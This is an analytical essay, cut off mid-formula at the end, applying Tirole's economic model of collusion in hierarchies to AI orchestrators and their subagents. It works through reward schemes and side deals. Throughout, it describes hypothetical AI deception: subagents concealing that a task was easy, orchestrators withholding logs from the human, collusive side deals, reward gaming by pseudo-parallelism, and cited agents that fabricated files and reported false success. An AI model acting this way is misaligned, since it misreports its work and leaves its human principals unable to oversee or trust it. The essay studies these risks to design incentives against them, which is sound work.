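# Collusion between an AI supervisor and its AI subagents against the human they work for

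## The three parties and what counts as collusion between them

Economists have studied collusion in hierarchies since the 1980s. An owner who cannot watch a worker hires a supervisor to watch and report back. The supervisor and the worker may both do better if the report leaves something out, in which case the owner pays for supervision without learning the truth. Jean Tirole gave the problem its standard form in 1986, in a model with a principal, a supervisor and an agent.

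In many AI systems now, a person gives a task to a large language model, a program that produces text and can operate other software. This model, the orchestrator, divides the task among other language models, called subagents. It then judges what they send back and writes a single report. In economists' terms, the person is the principal, for whom the others work. The subagent is the agent, which does the productive work, and the orchestrator is the supervisor, which observes the agent and reports to the principal. AI researchers use "agent" more loosely, for any model that acts through tools, so they would call the orchestrator an agent too. Collusion here means that the orchestrator and a subagent mislead the person together.

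### How an orchestrator system runs

In *MS-Eval* (2026), Ding, Wang and colleagues note that mainstream tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support this kind of delegation. The Research feature of the AI model Claude is a well-documented case. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the feature's stages in an engineering post, *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025).

The human begins by stating a task. The statement is always incomplete, because writing down every contingency would take too much effort (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). The human often does not yet know how hard the task is.

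The orchestrator then makes a plan and decides how much effort the task deserves. Anthropic wrote rules of thumb into the orchestrator's instructions: one subagent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and possibly more than ten subagents for complex research. The human doesn't see the estimate of difficulty behind these budgets or whether it was any good, and it will often be wrong. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for delegating tasks between AIs, expect subcontractors to frequently overrun their allocation or need more, because precise budget estimates are hard in complex environments.

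Each Claude subagent needs a brief that gives it an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The human normally doesn't read these briefs. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a research system, the orchestrator creates its subagents through tool calls as it works, so the human has no fixed set of subagents to inspect beforehand either.

Each subagent works in its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. It returns a short summary. The human doesn't see its searches, dead ends and intermediate files, and the orchestrator sees little of them. Ding and colleagues allowed each model in their tests at most 100 steps and two hours, and no human intervened during a run. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps a subagent's raw record isolated and sends the orchestrator only a report that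 has passed a check. The checker is the same underlying model as the orchestrator and the subagent, with different instructions.

The orchestrator judges the subagents' reports and decides what to do next. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), it reads the reports, the assignments still running and the budget, and then dispatches more subagents, waits or stops. The human does not see why the orchestrator gave one subagent more work and another none.

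Finally, the orchestrator reports. Tomašev and colleagues give an example of what one AI might report about another's work: subtask completed, quality score 0.87, five GPU-hours consumed. Nobody can tell from this report whether the work needed five GPU-hours.

Much of this is invisible by default but could be made visible. When users complained that Claude's Research feature missed obvious information, Anthropic's staff could not see why until they added full tracing of the system's runs. But someone has to read the traces, and people who delegate a job are unlikely to read thousands of steps of it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites company figures of up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps for one system, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

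### An easy task with a hard task's budget

Suppose a subagent receives a budget suited to a hard task, but the task turns out to be easy, perhaps because most of the solution was already in a folder. If nobody above the subagent learns this, it can do little work and still appear to have overcome a real difficulty. It gains because its principal does not know how easy the task was, an advantage economists call an information rent. Now suppose the orchestrator finds a log that proves the task was easy. It can include the log in its report or leave it out.

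A report can prove something only if it contains hard information, which its holder can hide but cannot forge. Soft information is a claim that nobody can verify, such as an orchestrator's remark that the task seemed easy. An orchestrator with hard information can mislead only by withholding it. With soft information it can also make things up, so it could threaten an honest subagent with a false report. A log is hard information if the surrounding software keeps it automatically and the models cannot write to it. A subagent's own account of its efforts is soft. During training, Wu and colleagues give a separate judging model the captured outputs of the subagent's tools along with the subagent's report, so that it doesn't have to rely on the report alone.

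The other distinction concerns who sets the agent's rewards. Rewards are centralized when the principal sets them for the supervisor and the agent directly, and decentralized when the principal rewards only the supervisor, which then rewards the agent. One AI system can have both arrangements. In the training scheme of Wu and colleagues, the judging model, which the trainer controls, decides how much of the team's reward or blame a subagent inherits. The orchestrator has no part in that decision, but it assigns the tasks once the system is working for a user.

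### What a reward is when the parties are language models

A human supervisor can take a bribe and spend it, but "reward" for a language model can mean at least four things, and the economic analogy fits some of them better than others.

The most literal is a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a trainer scores a model's attempts and adjusts its internal parameters, or weights, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Zhang sorts the signals in use for teams of models into eight families and works through the published formula for the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K2.6:

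*r*(orchestrator) = *r*(performance) + λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish)

The first term rewards success at the task, the second rewards a real speed-up from parallel work, and the third rewards subagents finishing their assignments. Moonshot shrinks λ₁ and λ₂ to zero as training goes on, so the orchestrator eventually gains nothing from busywork. The subagents stay frozen during this training, so they don't learn from these rewards.

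Wu and colleagues train both tiers. They run several complete attempts at the same question and compute for each the team's advantage *A*, the amount by which its score beats the average, divided by the spread of the scores. The orchestrator receives *A* unchanged. A subagent whose report the judge labels helpful receives max(*A*, 0), so a team failure cannot count against it. If the label is harmful, the subagent receives min(*A*, 0), so a team success cannot count in its favour. If the label is neutral, it receives *A*. The trainers then scale these amounts. Unlike the supervisor and agent in Tirole's economic model, who were separate people with separate finances, both roles here run on the same weights, so whatever the trainer rewards in one role can alter behaviour in the other.

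A reward can also be just a promise. Gabison and Xian mention "verbal tipping", which means promising the model a tip in the prompt. This can improve the model's performance even though no money is paid.

A subagent also benefits indirectly from a larger compute budget, because more steps and more text make it more likely to succeed, and other rewards track success. When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the amount of text the models processed explained 80 percent of the variance in performance by itself.

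The fourth kind is reselection. In *BOAD* (2025), a method for assembling teams of programming models, a judging model decides for each run whether a subagent's contribution helped, even if the run failed. The subagent's score is the average of these verdicts, and the method uses the scores to help choose which candidates to pick again. Tomašev and colleagues expect reputation to have a similar effect in future markets of AI agents, because a damaged reputation would reduce an agent's later earnings.

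Models can collude in this sense without wanting anything. Saying that a subagent gains from silence about an easy task can just mean that silence leads to higher scores, and that training or selection then makes silence more common. The promise of a reward in a prompt is a partial exception because it works only if the model responds to the idea of a reward, but experimenters can measure that response without settling what causes it.

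Economic theory assumes that agents respond consistently to incentives, and researchers disagree about how well this assumption fits language models. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, defend it as a deliberate simplification that may fit language models better than people, because developers explicitly train models to optimize an objective. Gabison and Xian are more doubtful. They argue that developers generally do not aim for rationality, and that a model's behaviour can change when someone merely rephrases the prompt. This doubt is strongest for a single run, because a subagent that never trained under a given incentive scheme, and that disappears once it has reported, has no stake in the scheme of the kind the theory needs. Incentive arguments are stronger where the same rules have shaped a model over many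 rounds of training or selection.

### Two tiers or three

Rauba and colleagues also offer the clearest case for applying this branch of economics to AI systems, but with two parties instead of three. They define the supervising model as the principal. It splits the task, assigns the parts, observes the subagents' outputs and combines them. The subagent has private information because it has read things the supervisor has not, its weights are hard to interpret, and it may disclose its reasoning selectively or not at all. Its goals may also differ from the supervisor's, and Rauba and colleagues support this by citing studies of models that misreport to users. Two problems familiar from economics result. They are moral hazard, in which the agent hides what it does, and adverse selection, in which it hides what kind of agent it is or what it knows, as the subagent that keeps quiet about an easy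 task does.

They consider human principals, but only in a separate pair made up of a human and the model they supervise. They argue that a human lacks the time to monitor a model fully, while a supervising model runs short of space in its context window. They never consider a chain that includes the human, the supervising model and the subagent.

A model with two tiers, a principal and an agent, can describe a subagent that fools its orchestrator, but it can't describe the two colluding against the human. Rauba and colleagues measure damage as agency loss, the gap between what the principal intended and what the system did. If the orchestrator is the principal, a padded budget that suits the orchestrator causes no loss. If the human is the principal and everything below is treated as a single agent, the loss reappears, but the human can no longer reward one model for exposing the other,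 which was the point of having a supervisor.

Whether a well-trained orchestrator shares the human's aims, in which case the third tier adds nothing, depends on what its training rewarded. Wu and colleagues reward their orchestrator only for a correct final answer, with no term for the text or steps it uses. This gives the orchestrator an incentive to make sure a subagent's findings are true, but no particular incentive to tell anyone that the work could have used less text or fewer steps.

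Tomašev and colleagues come closer to the three-tier reading. They describe chains in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C. B checks C's work and sends A a signed summary. A does not watch C but checks B's ability to monitor, which a trusted third party might certify. They concede that a human at the head of a long chain cannot reasonably audit the far end. But the signature shows only who issued the summary, and the certificate shows only that B is able to check C's work, so B could still leave out what it found. Their list of threats includes collusion across a market, such as agents fixing prices or blacklisting competitors, but not a private understanding between B and C. Gabison and Xian, writing about legal liability, argue that the human is further removed from the subagents than from the head agent, and is more open to manipulation by the head agent.

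### Telling collusion from what resembles it

Gabison and Xian define agent collusion as collaboration between agents that harms others. That definition is too broad here, since it would include two models that faithfully carry out a human's harmful order. Under a narrower test, collusion requires that the orchestrator and the subagent both held the relevant information and both departed from what the human asked. A model held the information if it was in the text available to the model when it wrote its report. A good trace can show this without any claim about the model's mind.

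If the subagent conceals that the task was easy and the log never reaches the orchestrator, the subagent has deceived the orchestrator, not colluded with it. This may well be common. Wu and colleagues designed their training scheme to account for misleading subagent reports, which can appear even in successful runs.

A shared error can look like collusion. Zhang uses the name "verifier collusion" for what happens when a verifying model comes from the same family as the model it scores and the two drift together until the score is uninformative. This can happen without either model hiding anything, even though the name suggests a deal. Misjudgment can also look like deliberate budget padding. Early versions of Anthropic's system launched 50 subagents for simple queries. Ding and colleagues judged the main model efficient enough alone on 77 of their 166 test tasks, and they count any delegation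 of the actual work on those tasks as unnecessary. An orchestrator that overspends on such a task may just have failed to recognize that it was easy.

The orchestrator can also mislead the human without the subagents' help. In the running example, the subagent says that the task was easy, and the orchestrator drops the remark from its report. Zhang describes a related failure in training, pseudo-parallelism, in which an orchestrator collects a bonus for working in parallel by launching subagents that only follow their briefs and do no useful work.

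Legitimate coordination is the hardest of these to separate from collusion, because an orchestrator system is meant to leave things out. Subagents condense what they find, and the orchestrator condenses it again. An omission is a departure only if the human asked for the omitted information, and human instructions, as noted, are incomplete. If nobody asked how difficult the task was or what it really cost, silence about the log may be poor service, but it doesn't meet the second half of the test. For such silence to count as collusion, the human must have asked both the orchestrator and the subagents for the information in advance.

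The test does not show that the orchestrator and subagent made a bargain. Two models with the same training might each shade their reports in the same direction without any exchange between them, and the human would be just as badly informed. The remedy depends on the cause. If the orchestrator keeps quiet because of something it gets from the subagent, a larger reward for disclosure might change its behavior. If both keep quiet out of a common habit, there is no bargain to disrupt, and the trainer has to change the habit itself.

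## When a side deal pays: Tirole's model step by step

The reward for disclosure needed to break up a bargain between an orchestrator and a subagent depends on how much the subagent would lose from disclosure and how much of its offer reaches the orchestrator. This reasoning goes back to Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) and the journal article that followed under the same title (1986). The working paper deals mainly with an agent who may hide a lack of effort. In the article, the agent may also hide that the job was easy, so the article is a closer match for a subagent that found most of the solution in a folder.

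### Who sees what, and who moves when

In the working paper, only the agent produces anything. The agent chooses how hard to work, which the principal cannot see. All three parties see the outcome, which tends to be better when the agent works harder but also depends on luck. The supervisor also sees other information, such as a sample of the agent's work, and reports on it. Tirole calls what a party observes on the job "primitive information" and what it passes on "communicative information". The two can differ because the supervisor can misreport.

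Events happen in this order:

1. The principal offers contracts to the supervisor and the agent, who accept if they expect to do at least as well as they could elsewhere.
2. The supervisor and the agent may make a private arrangement.
3. The agent chooses how hard to work.
4. The outcome appears, and the supervisor makes an observation.
5. The supervisor reports, and all three parties see the report.
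6. The principal pays what the contracts require for that outcome and that report, and any private payment changes hands.

Tirole assumes the supervisor and the agent are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain income to a gamble with the same average. The principal is risk-neutral and cares only about the average. So if the principal makes either of their incomes uncertain, it has to pay that person a little extra to compensate for the risk.

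The model limits what the supervisor can report. In the working paper's main example, the supervisor can report fewer faults than the sample contained but not more, because the agent could challenge an invented fault. In the 1986 article, the supervisor's evidence is hard information.

### Visible payments and a flat wage

Suppose first that the principal can see every payment between the supervisor and the agent. Tirole calls this an overt reward structure. Pay depends only on the outcome and the report, and each party signs knowing what the other contracts contain. The principal can get a truthful report by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, because the supervisor then gains nothing by lying. A fixed wage also carries no risk, so it is the cheapest pay that a risk-averse supervisor will accept.

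A supervisor on a fixed wage gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth, but Tirole notes in a footnote that an arbitrarily small bonus for reporting faults makes honesty strictly better. The principal can then set the agent's pay as if the principal had made the observation directly, so the three tiers work like two, and supervision costs only the supervisor's wage. In the running example, the orchestrator would receive the same reward whether or not it attached the log, and the subagent could not give it anything for leaving the log out.

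### Hidden payments and the worthless supervisor

The flat wage also makes the supervisor easy to bribe. Because it earns the same whatever it reports, it will change its report for a small favour, provided the principal cannot see the favour.

Tirole's example is a workshop. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a fixed-size sample and reports the number of faults. The principal sees only that the pieces have arrived and cannot tie anyone's pay to the pieces' true quality. The principal pays the engineer, who then makes a separate agreement with the worker.

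Suppose the principal pays the engineer 100, less 10 for each reported fault, and hopes that the engineer will pass the penalty on to the worker. An engineer who finds five faults can report them and receive 50, or report none and receive 100. The engineer and the worker can share the extra 50, so the engineer reports no faults, and the worker has no reason to be careful. If the principal instead pays 10 for each reported fault, the engineer reports them all, but every additional fault brings in more money for the two to share.

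Tirole's appendix gives the general argument. Let *R*(*r*) be what the principal pays for a report of *r* faults. When the sample contains *s* faults, the engineer and the worker can together collect the highest *R*(*r*) for any *r* from zero to *s*. More faults only widen their choice of reports, so their joint income never falls when the work gets worse. Careful work takes effort and adds nothing to that income, so under any payment schedule their best private agreement is for the worker to make the least possible effort. The principal can therefore do no better than a constant payment, but then the engineer's wage buys nothing and the principal is better off without an engineer. If side payments were visible, the principal could have had all the engineer's information for one wage.

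In this example the engineer and the worker sign their agreement after the main contract. Tirole then shows that secret payments alongside visible contracts have the same effect, because the agent responds only to the sum of visible and hidden pay. The supervisor and the agent can therefore undo any incentives the principal builds into the visible pay. In his model it doesn't matter whether the principal pays the agent directly or through the supervisor, though he thinks direct payment may make hidden payments easier to limit in practice.

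Tirole says that the supervisor is not always useless. The result depends on the principal observing only delivery. If the principal can observe something related to quality, such as later complaints from customers, the supervisor's pay can depend on it, which gives the supervisor a reason to press the agent for better work. The workshop result also depends on the worker controlling the number of faults. A subagent usually can't make a task easy to share a reward for reporting that it was easy, so paying for evidence is more promising in the running example than in the workshop.

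### A supervisor who bears the whole result

Hidden payments do no harm in one special case, when the supervisor is risk-neutral and the outcome is measured in money that captures everything relevant to the principal's income. The principal can then take a fixed sum and leave the supervisor with whatever remains. If the agent slacks, the supervisor bears the loss and has no reason to deceive the principal. Economists call a supervisor in this position a residual claimant, an idea Tirole takes from Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz. Mookherjee's (2009) survey, *Incentives in Hierarchies*, describes the arrangement as selling the firm to the supervisor.

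An orchestrator would be in this position if its reward equalled the value of the result to the human minus the cost of everything used to produce it. The orchestrator that Wu and colleagues trained would come closer to this if its reward subtracted the cost of compute. But Tirole's condition requires an outcome that someone can readily observe, and a person who delegates research often can't tell how good the report is until much later, if at all.

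### An agent who hides an easy job

In the 1986 article, as Mookherjee restates it, the agent has a second thing to hide. The agent produces revenue θ + *a*, where θ is productivity, which may be high or low, and *a* is effort. The agent learns θ before choosing *a*. Effort costs the agent *v*(*a*), which rises more and more steeply as *a* increases. The principal sees the revenue but not θ or *a*.

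Suppose that *v*(*a*) = *a*²/20 and that high productivity exceeds low productivity by 4. When productivity is low, the efficient effort is 10, because one more unit of effort would then cost as much as it produces. This effort costs the agent 5, so the principal has to pay at least 5 for it. When productivity is high, the agent can produce the same revenue with an effort of 6, which costs only 1.8. The agent could therefore gain 3.2 by claiming that productivity is low. To prevent this, the principal has to let the agent earn 3.2 beyond the cost of effort when productivity is high, a surplus called the agent's information rent.

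The principal can reduce the rent by asking for less when productivity is low. An effort of 8 costs the agent 3.2, and an agent with high productivity could match the result with an effort of 4, at a cost of 0.8, so the rent falls to 2.4. When productivity is low, the lower target wastes 0.2, because revenue falls by 2 and cost by only 1.8. When productivity is high, it saves 0.8 in rent. If the two cases are equally likely, the principal should choose the lower target.

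A supervisor can save the principal some of this rent. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence of the agent's productivity and sometimes finds nothing. If the evidence proves that productivity is high and the supervisor reports it honestly, the principal can withhold the rent. The rent is therefore the collusion stake, the most the agent would pay the supervisor to stay silent. The agent knows what evidence the supervisor has, and Tirole assumes that the two can make a binding side deal with no value lost in the transfer. Under these assumptions, a supervisor on a fixed salary will accept the agent's offer to hide the evidence.

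In Tirole's solution, the principal rewards the supervisor for disclosing evidence of high productivity and also reduces the agent's rent, which leaves the agent less to bribe with. The reward makes the supervisor's income uncertain, so the principal has to compensate a risk-averse supervisor, and the smaller rent means weaker incentives for the agent. How much the principal loses depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. The principal loses nothing if the supervisor is risk-neutral, but if the supervisor is infinitely risk-averse, the principal can't use rewards at all and has to eliminate the agent's rent.

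Even then, Mookherjee explains, a supervisor who costs little is worth hiring. Evidence that productivity is low helps the agent, so the supervisor and the agent both want the principal to see it. The same holds for an orchestrator with proof that a task was hard. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and the orchestrator finds proof for 60 percent of those and always passes it on. Even if it suppresses every proof that a task was easy, its silence raises the probability that the task was easy from 0.5 to about 0.71, because most hard tasks come with proof.

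### How large the reward must be

In practice, the supervisor usually gains less from a side deal than the agent gives up. Workers, for example, may give up more to keep a workshop quiet than the quiet is worth to their foreman. The transfer efficiency, *k*, is the amount the supervisor receives for each unit the agent gives up.

Let *D* be the collusion stake and *r* the reward that the human offers the orchestrator for proof that the task was easy. The subagent will give up at most *D* to keep the proof from the human, so its best offer is worth *k* · *D* to the orchestrator. Suppose *D* is 100, *k* is 0.8 and *r* is 50. The subagent can give up 70, of which 56 reaches the orchestrator. The orchestrator gains 6 compared with reporting, and the subagent keeps 30 that it would have lost. With a reward of 80 or more, no offer that the subagent would be willing to make could beat the reward.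 (At exactly 80 the orchestrator might be indifferent, and the usual assumption is that it then reports.) The contract is therefore collusion-proof if

*r* ≥ *k* · *D*

The 1986 article has no such loss, and honest reporting is expensive there because the supervisor is risk-averse. Tirole's *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* (1992) takes the losses in side deals as given. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) connects the two approaches by deriving the losses from the supervisor's risk aversion, and finds that they depend on the size of the stake. A single fixed *k* is therefore a simplification, and someone who measured it with small stakes could set the wrong rewards for large ones.

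The numbers in this version of the running example are invented. The task is easy with probability 0.5. If it is easy, the orchestrator finds proof of this with probability 0.6. Without proof, the human has to grant the budget for a hard task, which is 100 credits more than an easy task needs. This excess is the stake. The table counts only overspending and the reward for disclosure, and leaves out the orchestrator's basic cost.

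| Arrangement | Loss if the task is easy and proof exists (probability 0.3) | Loss if the task is easy and no proof exists (probability 0.2) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Honest supervisor on flat pay | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Collusion-proof reward, *k* = 0.2 | 20 | 100 | 26 |
| Collusion-proof reward, *k* = 0.8 | 80 | 100 | 44 |
| Collusion-proof reward, *k* = 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

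With a collusion-proof reward, the expected loss is 20 + 30*k*. An honest orchestrator would save the human 30 credits, but the human must give it a share *k* of that saving to keep it honest. At *k* = 1 the whole saving goes to the orchestrator, so the human learns the truth but would have been just as well off without supervision.

The definition allows *k* to exceed 1, because a favour may take a subagent almost no effort and still be worth a lot to the orchestrator. A flattering account of the orchestrator's planning could be such a favour if it raised the orchestrator's score. When *k* is above 1, a collusion-proof reward would cost more than the overspending it prevents, so the human should either accept the overspending or find a way to block the favour.

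The example also shows why collusion leads to weaker incentives. If the human trims the budget for supposedly hard tasks, each credit this takes off the stake saves 0.2 credits on average when the orchestrator is honest, and 0.2 + 0.3*k* when it would collude. At *k* = 0.8 the second figure is 0.44, more than twice the first, so the human has more reason to keep these budgets tight, which leaves less for the tasks that really are hard.

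In these figures, the reward comes out of the human's own credits. If the reward is a training score instead, the human does not lose the 30*k* by awarding it. The supervisor must still value the score more than whatever the subagent can offer.

### The collusion-proofness principle and its limits

According to Tirole, as Mookherjee restates him, the principal need only consider collusion-proof contracts, because no other contract does better. Economists call this the collusion-proofness principle. It implies that the principal can't do better by letting some side deals happen instead of paying to prevent them all.

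In Tirole's model, the human can foresee the side deal and write its result into the contract. Suppose a subagent would receive 100 credits too many and give up 70 of them for the orchestrator's silence, of which the orchestrator would receive 56. The human could instead offer the subagent 30 and the orchestrator 56 directly. Both would be as well off as under the side deal, and the human would pay 86 instead of 100, because the 14 credits lost in the side payment would be saved. With *k* = 1, nothing is lost in the side payment, so the human would pay 100 either way. The human therefore never needs to allow the side deal, although copying its result may still be expensive.

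The principle assumes the human knows what deal the other two would make. If *k* varies and the human can't tell which orchestrator has which value, the human can lose less by letting some of them collude. Suppose nine orchestrators in ten have a *k* of 0.2 and the tenth has a *k* of 1. A reward of 100 keeps all of them honest, and the expected loss is 50. With a reward of 20, nine stay honest and the tenth suppresses its proof, but the expected loss falls to 28.4.

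The principal must also be able to commit to the contract, because an orchestrator that expects the human to withhold the reward after seeing the log has no reason to produce it. Soft information lets a supervisor threaten an honest agent with a false report, and the principal then sometimes does best to tolerate bribery. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) found that supervision based on soft information is still valuable when the supervisor and the agent collude without knowing everything about each other.

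### Why the human cannot simply charge for the reward

The result in the table assumes that the human cannot charge the orchestrator in advance for the job. At *k* = 0.8, the orchestrator receives 80 credits with probability 0.3, or 24 on average, so the human could charge it 24 credits up front. A risk-neutral orchestrator that had the credits would accept, since it would lose 24 in seven cases out of ten, gain 56 in the other three, and break even on average. It would still have the same incentive to disclose its proof, because the charge doesn't depend on what it reports. The human's expected loss would fall from 44 to 20, the same as with an honest orchestrator.

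Collusion costs the human something only if something prevents this. In the numerical example, the obstacle is limited liability, because the orchestrator has nothing to pay with in advance. In Tirole's model, the obstacle is risk aversion. A risk-averse supervisor would refuse a gamble that only breaks even, so the principal can recover only part of the expected reward and has to leave the supervisor enough to compensate for the risk.

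The choice of assumption also determines who gets the money. In Tirole's working paper, the principal anticipates the collusion and holds both lower tiers to what they could earn elsewhere, so neither profits from being able to collude. Under limited liability, the orchestrator keeps the reward and benefits from the threat of collusion even if it never colludes.

### Paying the supervisor not to look

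In the example so far, the subagent makes its offer after the orchestrator has found the log. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, call this ex post collusion and add an ex ante kind, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. They add a cost of supervision to Tirole's model, so a supervisor who doesn't monitor also saves that cost.

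Adding a search cost to the running example shows why this matters. Suppose searching costs the orchestrator 3 credits, *k* is 0.2 and the reward is 20, which is just enough to prevent collusion once the orchestrator has found the log. The subagent already knows that the task is easy. If the orchestrator searches, the subagent has a 60 percent chance of losing 100 credits, so it will give up as much as 60 to prevent the search, and 12 of those reach the orchestrator. The orchestrator can infer from the offer that the task is easy, since a subagent with a hard task would have nothing to lose from a search. If the orchestrator searches anyway, it can expect 0.6 × 20 − 3 = 9 credits, so it does better to accept the 12.

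The human has to raise the reward to 25 credits to make the search equally attractive. In general, the reward must rise by the cost of the search divided by the chance that it finds proof. If that chance were only 10 percent, the reward would have to rise by 30 credits, to 50. Bac and Küçükşenel come to a similar conclusion in their fuller model. The principal can ignore ex ante collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. In other cases, the principal prevents it by widening the gap between the supervisor's wage for a report with evidence and the wage for an empty one. Their 2005 working paper adds that for some parameter values the principal can ignore ex post collusion instead.

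This kind of deal would be hard to detect in an AI system. An orchestrator that never opened the log did not hold the relevant information, so it would not meet the earlier test for collusion. A trace would show only that it didn't look, perhaps to save its budget. The human could require the orchestrator to open certain files and then check the trace to see whether it did.

### What Tirole concluded about organizations

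If hidden payments are common, organizations should show signs of adapting to them. Tirole expects agents to face weak incentives, because principals get too little reliable information to base stronger ones on. He also expects principals to bypass their supervisors when they can, by inspecting the work themselves or sending in independent auditors.

Tirole also expects limits on the form of the rewards that supervisors hand out. A supervisor often has a fixed amount to divide among several agents, as with promotions or grades compared against a class average. Since the total does not depend on the supervisor's reports, the agents as a group cannot gain from exaggerated ones, though Tirole concedes that favouritism remains possible. A human could likewise give an orchestrator a fixed compute budget to divide among its subagents. The orchestrator could then give one subagent more only by giving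 the others less, although the total might still be far too large for the task.

Impersonal rules also restrain collusion, because they leave the supervisor little to decide. Tirole's example is a foreman who is not allowed to excuse a worker's absence, even though he alone knows whether the reason is good. Anthropic's rules of thumb for how many subagents and tool calls to use are similar, although Anthropic wrote them to help the orchestrator judge how much effort a task needs. They would restrain collusion only partly, because the orchestrator still decides whether a question counts as simple or complex.

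Tirole's most distinctive conclusion is that relationships between supervisors and agents should be short. People who make an illegal or secret agreement can't enforce it in court, and one of the main reasons they keep to it is that they expect to deal with each other again. Earlier economists mostly saw long relationships as helpful because they produce better information and discourage opportunism. Tirole's examples of short relationships include organizations that move their managers around, the mobile corps of senior French civil servants, and consulting firms, whose staff deal only briefly with each client. He makes the same point about anonymous refereeing at academic journals.

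Tirole's evidence is thin, and he describes much of it as casual observation. The most detailed comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a public accounting agency in Paris and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that managers had great difficulty getting information from foremen, who mostly sided with their workers. A foreman who defended his workers got a calmer workshop in return. Tirole also draws on studies of American defence procurement, in which contractors gave jobs to civil servants they had dealt with, and firms that had done plainly unsatisfactory work received desirable new contracts. Few of the favours involved money, and most were hard to prove, since a contractor can always say that it hired an official for his talent.

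These cases support the claim that supervisors cover for the people below them and exchange favours with them. They are much weaker evidence that organizations use rules and short relationships because of collusion. Tirole himself mentions other explanations. People may change jobs because they are bored or have stopped learning, rules can protect workers from their supervisors, and agents' dislike of risk may account for weak incentives. The theory is also hard to test by counting cases of collusion, because organizations that fear it will have arranged their incentives to prevent it.

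Tirole mentions that a sense of honour, social custom or reluctance to hurt someone face to face can sustain a side deal even between people who will not meet again. A subagent that disappears after one report will not meet its orchestrator again, so a deal between them would need some support other than the prospect of future dealings.

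## What could hold a side deal between AI models together

Tirole assumes, as economists usually do, that the supervisor and the agent can make a binding side deal. People can come close to this when they pay cash on the spot or expect to work together for years. An orchestrator and a subagent have no money to pay with and no court to enforce a deal, and they often meet only once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments on groups of AI agents, adds that such agents have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. Anthropic worries that this leaves agents unable to tell whom to trust, but it also makes a dishonest agreement hard to keep.

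A bargain also requires each party to know that the other exists. According to *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), subagents in deployed systems typically don't know that an orchestrator exists, because designers hide it to keep the system simple for users and to avoid disturbing the subagents. Such a subagent can't knowingly trade favours with the orchestrator, although it might still share the orchestrator's habits.

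### What each side can offer

| Offer | Worth something only if |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator: a lenient score | the score feeds into training or selection |
| Orchestrator: a larger budget | more steps make success more likely |
| Orchestrator: easy tasks | whoever compares results ignores how hard the tasks were |
| Orchestrator: choosing the subagent again | some part of the subagent lasts until the next job |
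| Subagent: silence | the orchestrator has something to hide, such as a wasteful plan |
| Subagent: flattering results | the human judges the orchestrator by results and can't check them |
| Subagent: a favourable account of the orchestrator's work | somebody asks the subagents about it |

A designer can remove some of the things an orchestrator could offer its subagents. In the training scheme of Wu and colleagues, a separate judge rates the subagents, so the orchestrator has no lenient scores to give. Budgets are valuable too, and they are harder to remove because the orchestrator's job is to divide up the work. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 tasks and found that a policy for allocating computing resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost.

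A subagent seems to give up very little by reporting flattering results. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a test of 11 widely used AI agents on simple reading, writing and searching tasks, in which the researchers deliberately broke something, such as a download. They found deception in all 11. In one pattern, the agent invented the contents of the missing file, saved them and reported success, although nobody had encouraged it to lie. These agents reported directly to a user, but if they would do the same for an orchestrator, *k* could be well above 1. However, a subagent that flatters everyone has little to offer in a side deal, because the orchestrator gets the false report of success whether or not it keeps quiet about the log.

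The two sides also can't exchange favours at the same instant, so whichever acts second needs some reason to keep its side of the deal. If the subagent goes first, by praising the orchestrator's planning in its report, the orchestrator can accept the praise and still hand over the log for the human's reward. If the orchestrator goes first, by keeping quiet, the subagent can then leave out the praise.

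### Repayment in a later round

The usual reason a side deal holds is that the orchestrator and the subagent will meet again. Suppose the task is easy in every round and the orchestrator hides the log, which saves the subagent its stake *D* of 100 credits. The subagent then owes a repayment *R* of 80. If it ever fails to pay, the orchestrator discloses the log in all later rounds. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the subagent puts on the next round compared with the present one. This weight combines the chance that a next round takes place with how much the prospect of that round affects the subagent's behaviour.

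Paying costs *R* now and preserves a net gain of *D* − *R* in each later round. The subagent does at least as well by paying if

δ(*D* − *R*) + δ²(*D* − *R*) + δ³(*D* − *R*) + … ≥ *R*

The left side adds up to δ(*D* − *R*)/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives δ*D* − δ*R* ≥ *R* − δ*R*, and therefore

δ ≥ *R* / *D*

A subagent needs a weight of at least 0.8 to repay 80 out of a stake of 100. With a weight of 0.5, it would repay at most 50.

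If a side deal holds only because the parties expect to deal again, the stake and *k* don't change, but the subagent can credibly promise at most δ · *D*. The collusion-proof reward therefore falls from *k* · *D* to *k* · δ · *D*, provided the repayment comes soon enough that the orchestrator doesn't discount it too. With *k* at 0.8, δ at 0.5 and *D* at 100 credits, the human needs to offer 40 credits, compared with 80 if the deal were binding.

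The condition is stricter when opportunities are rare. If only a share *p* of rounds brings an easy task and a log to hide, the same reasoning gives

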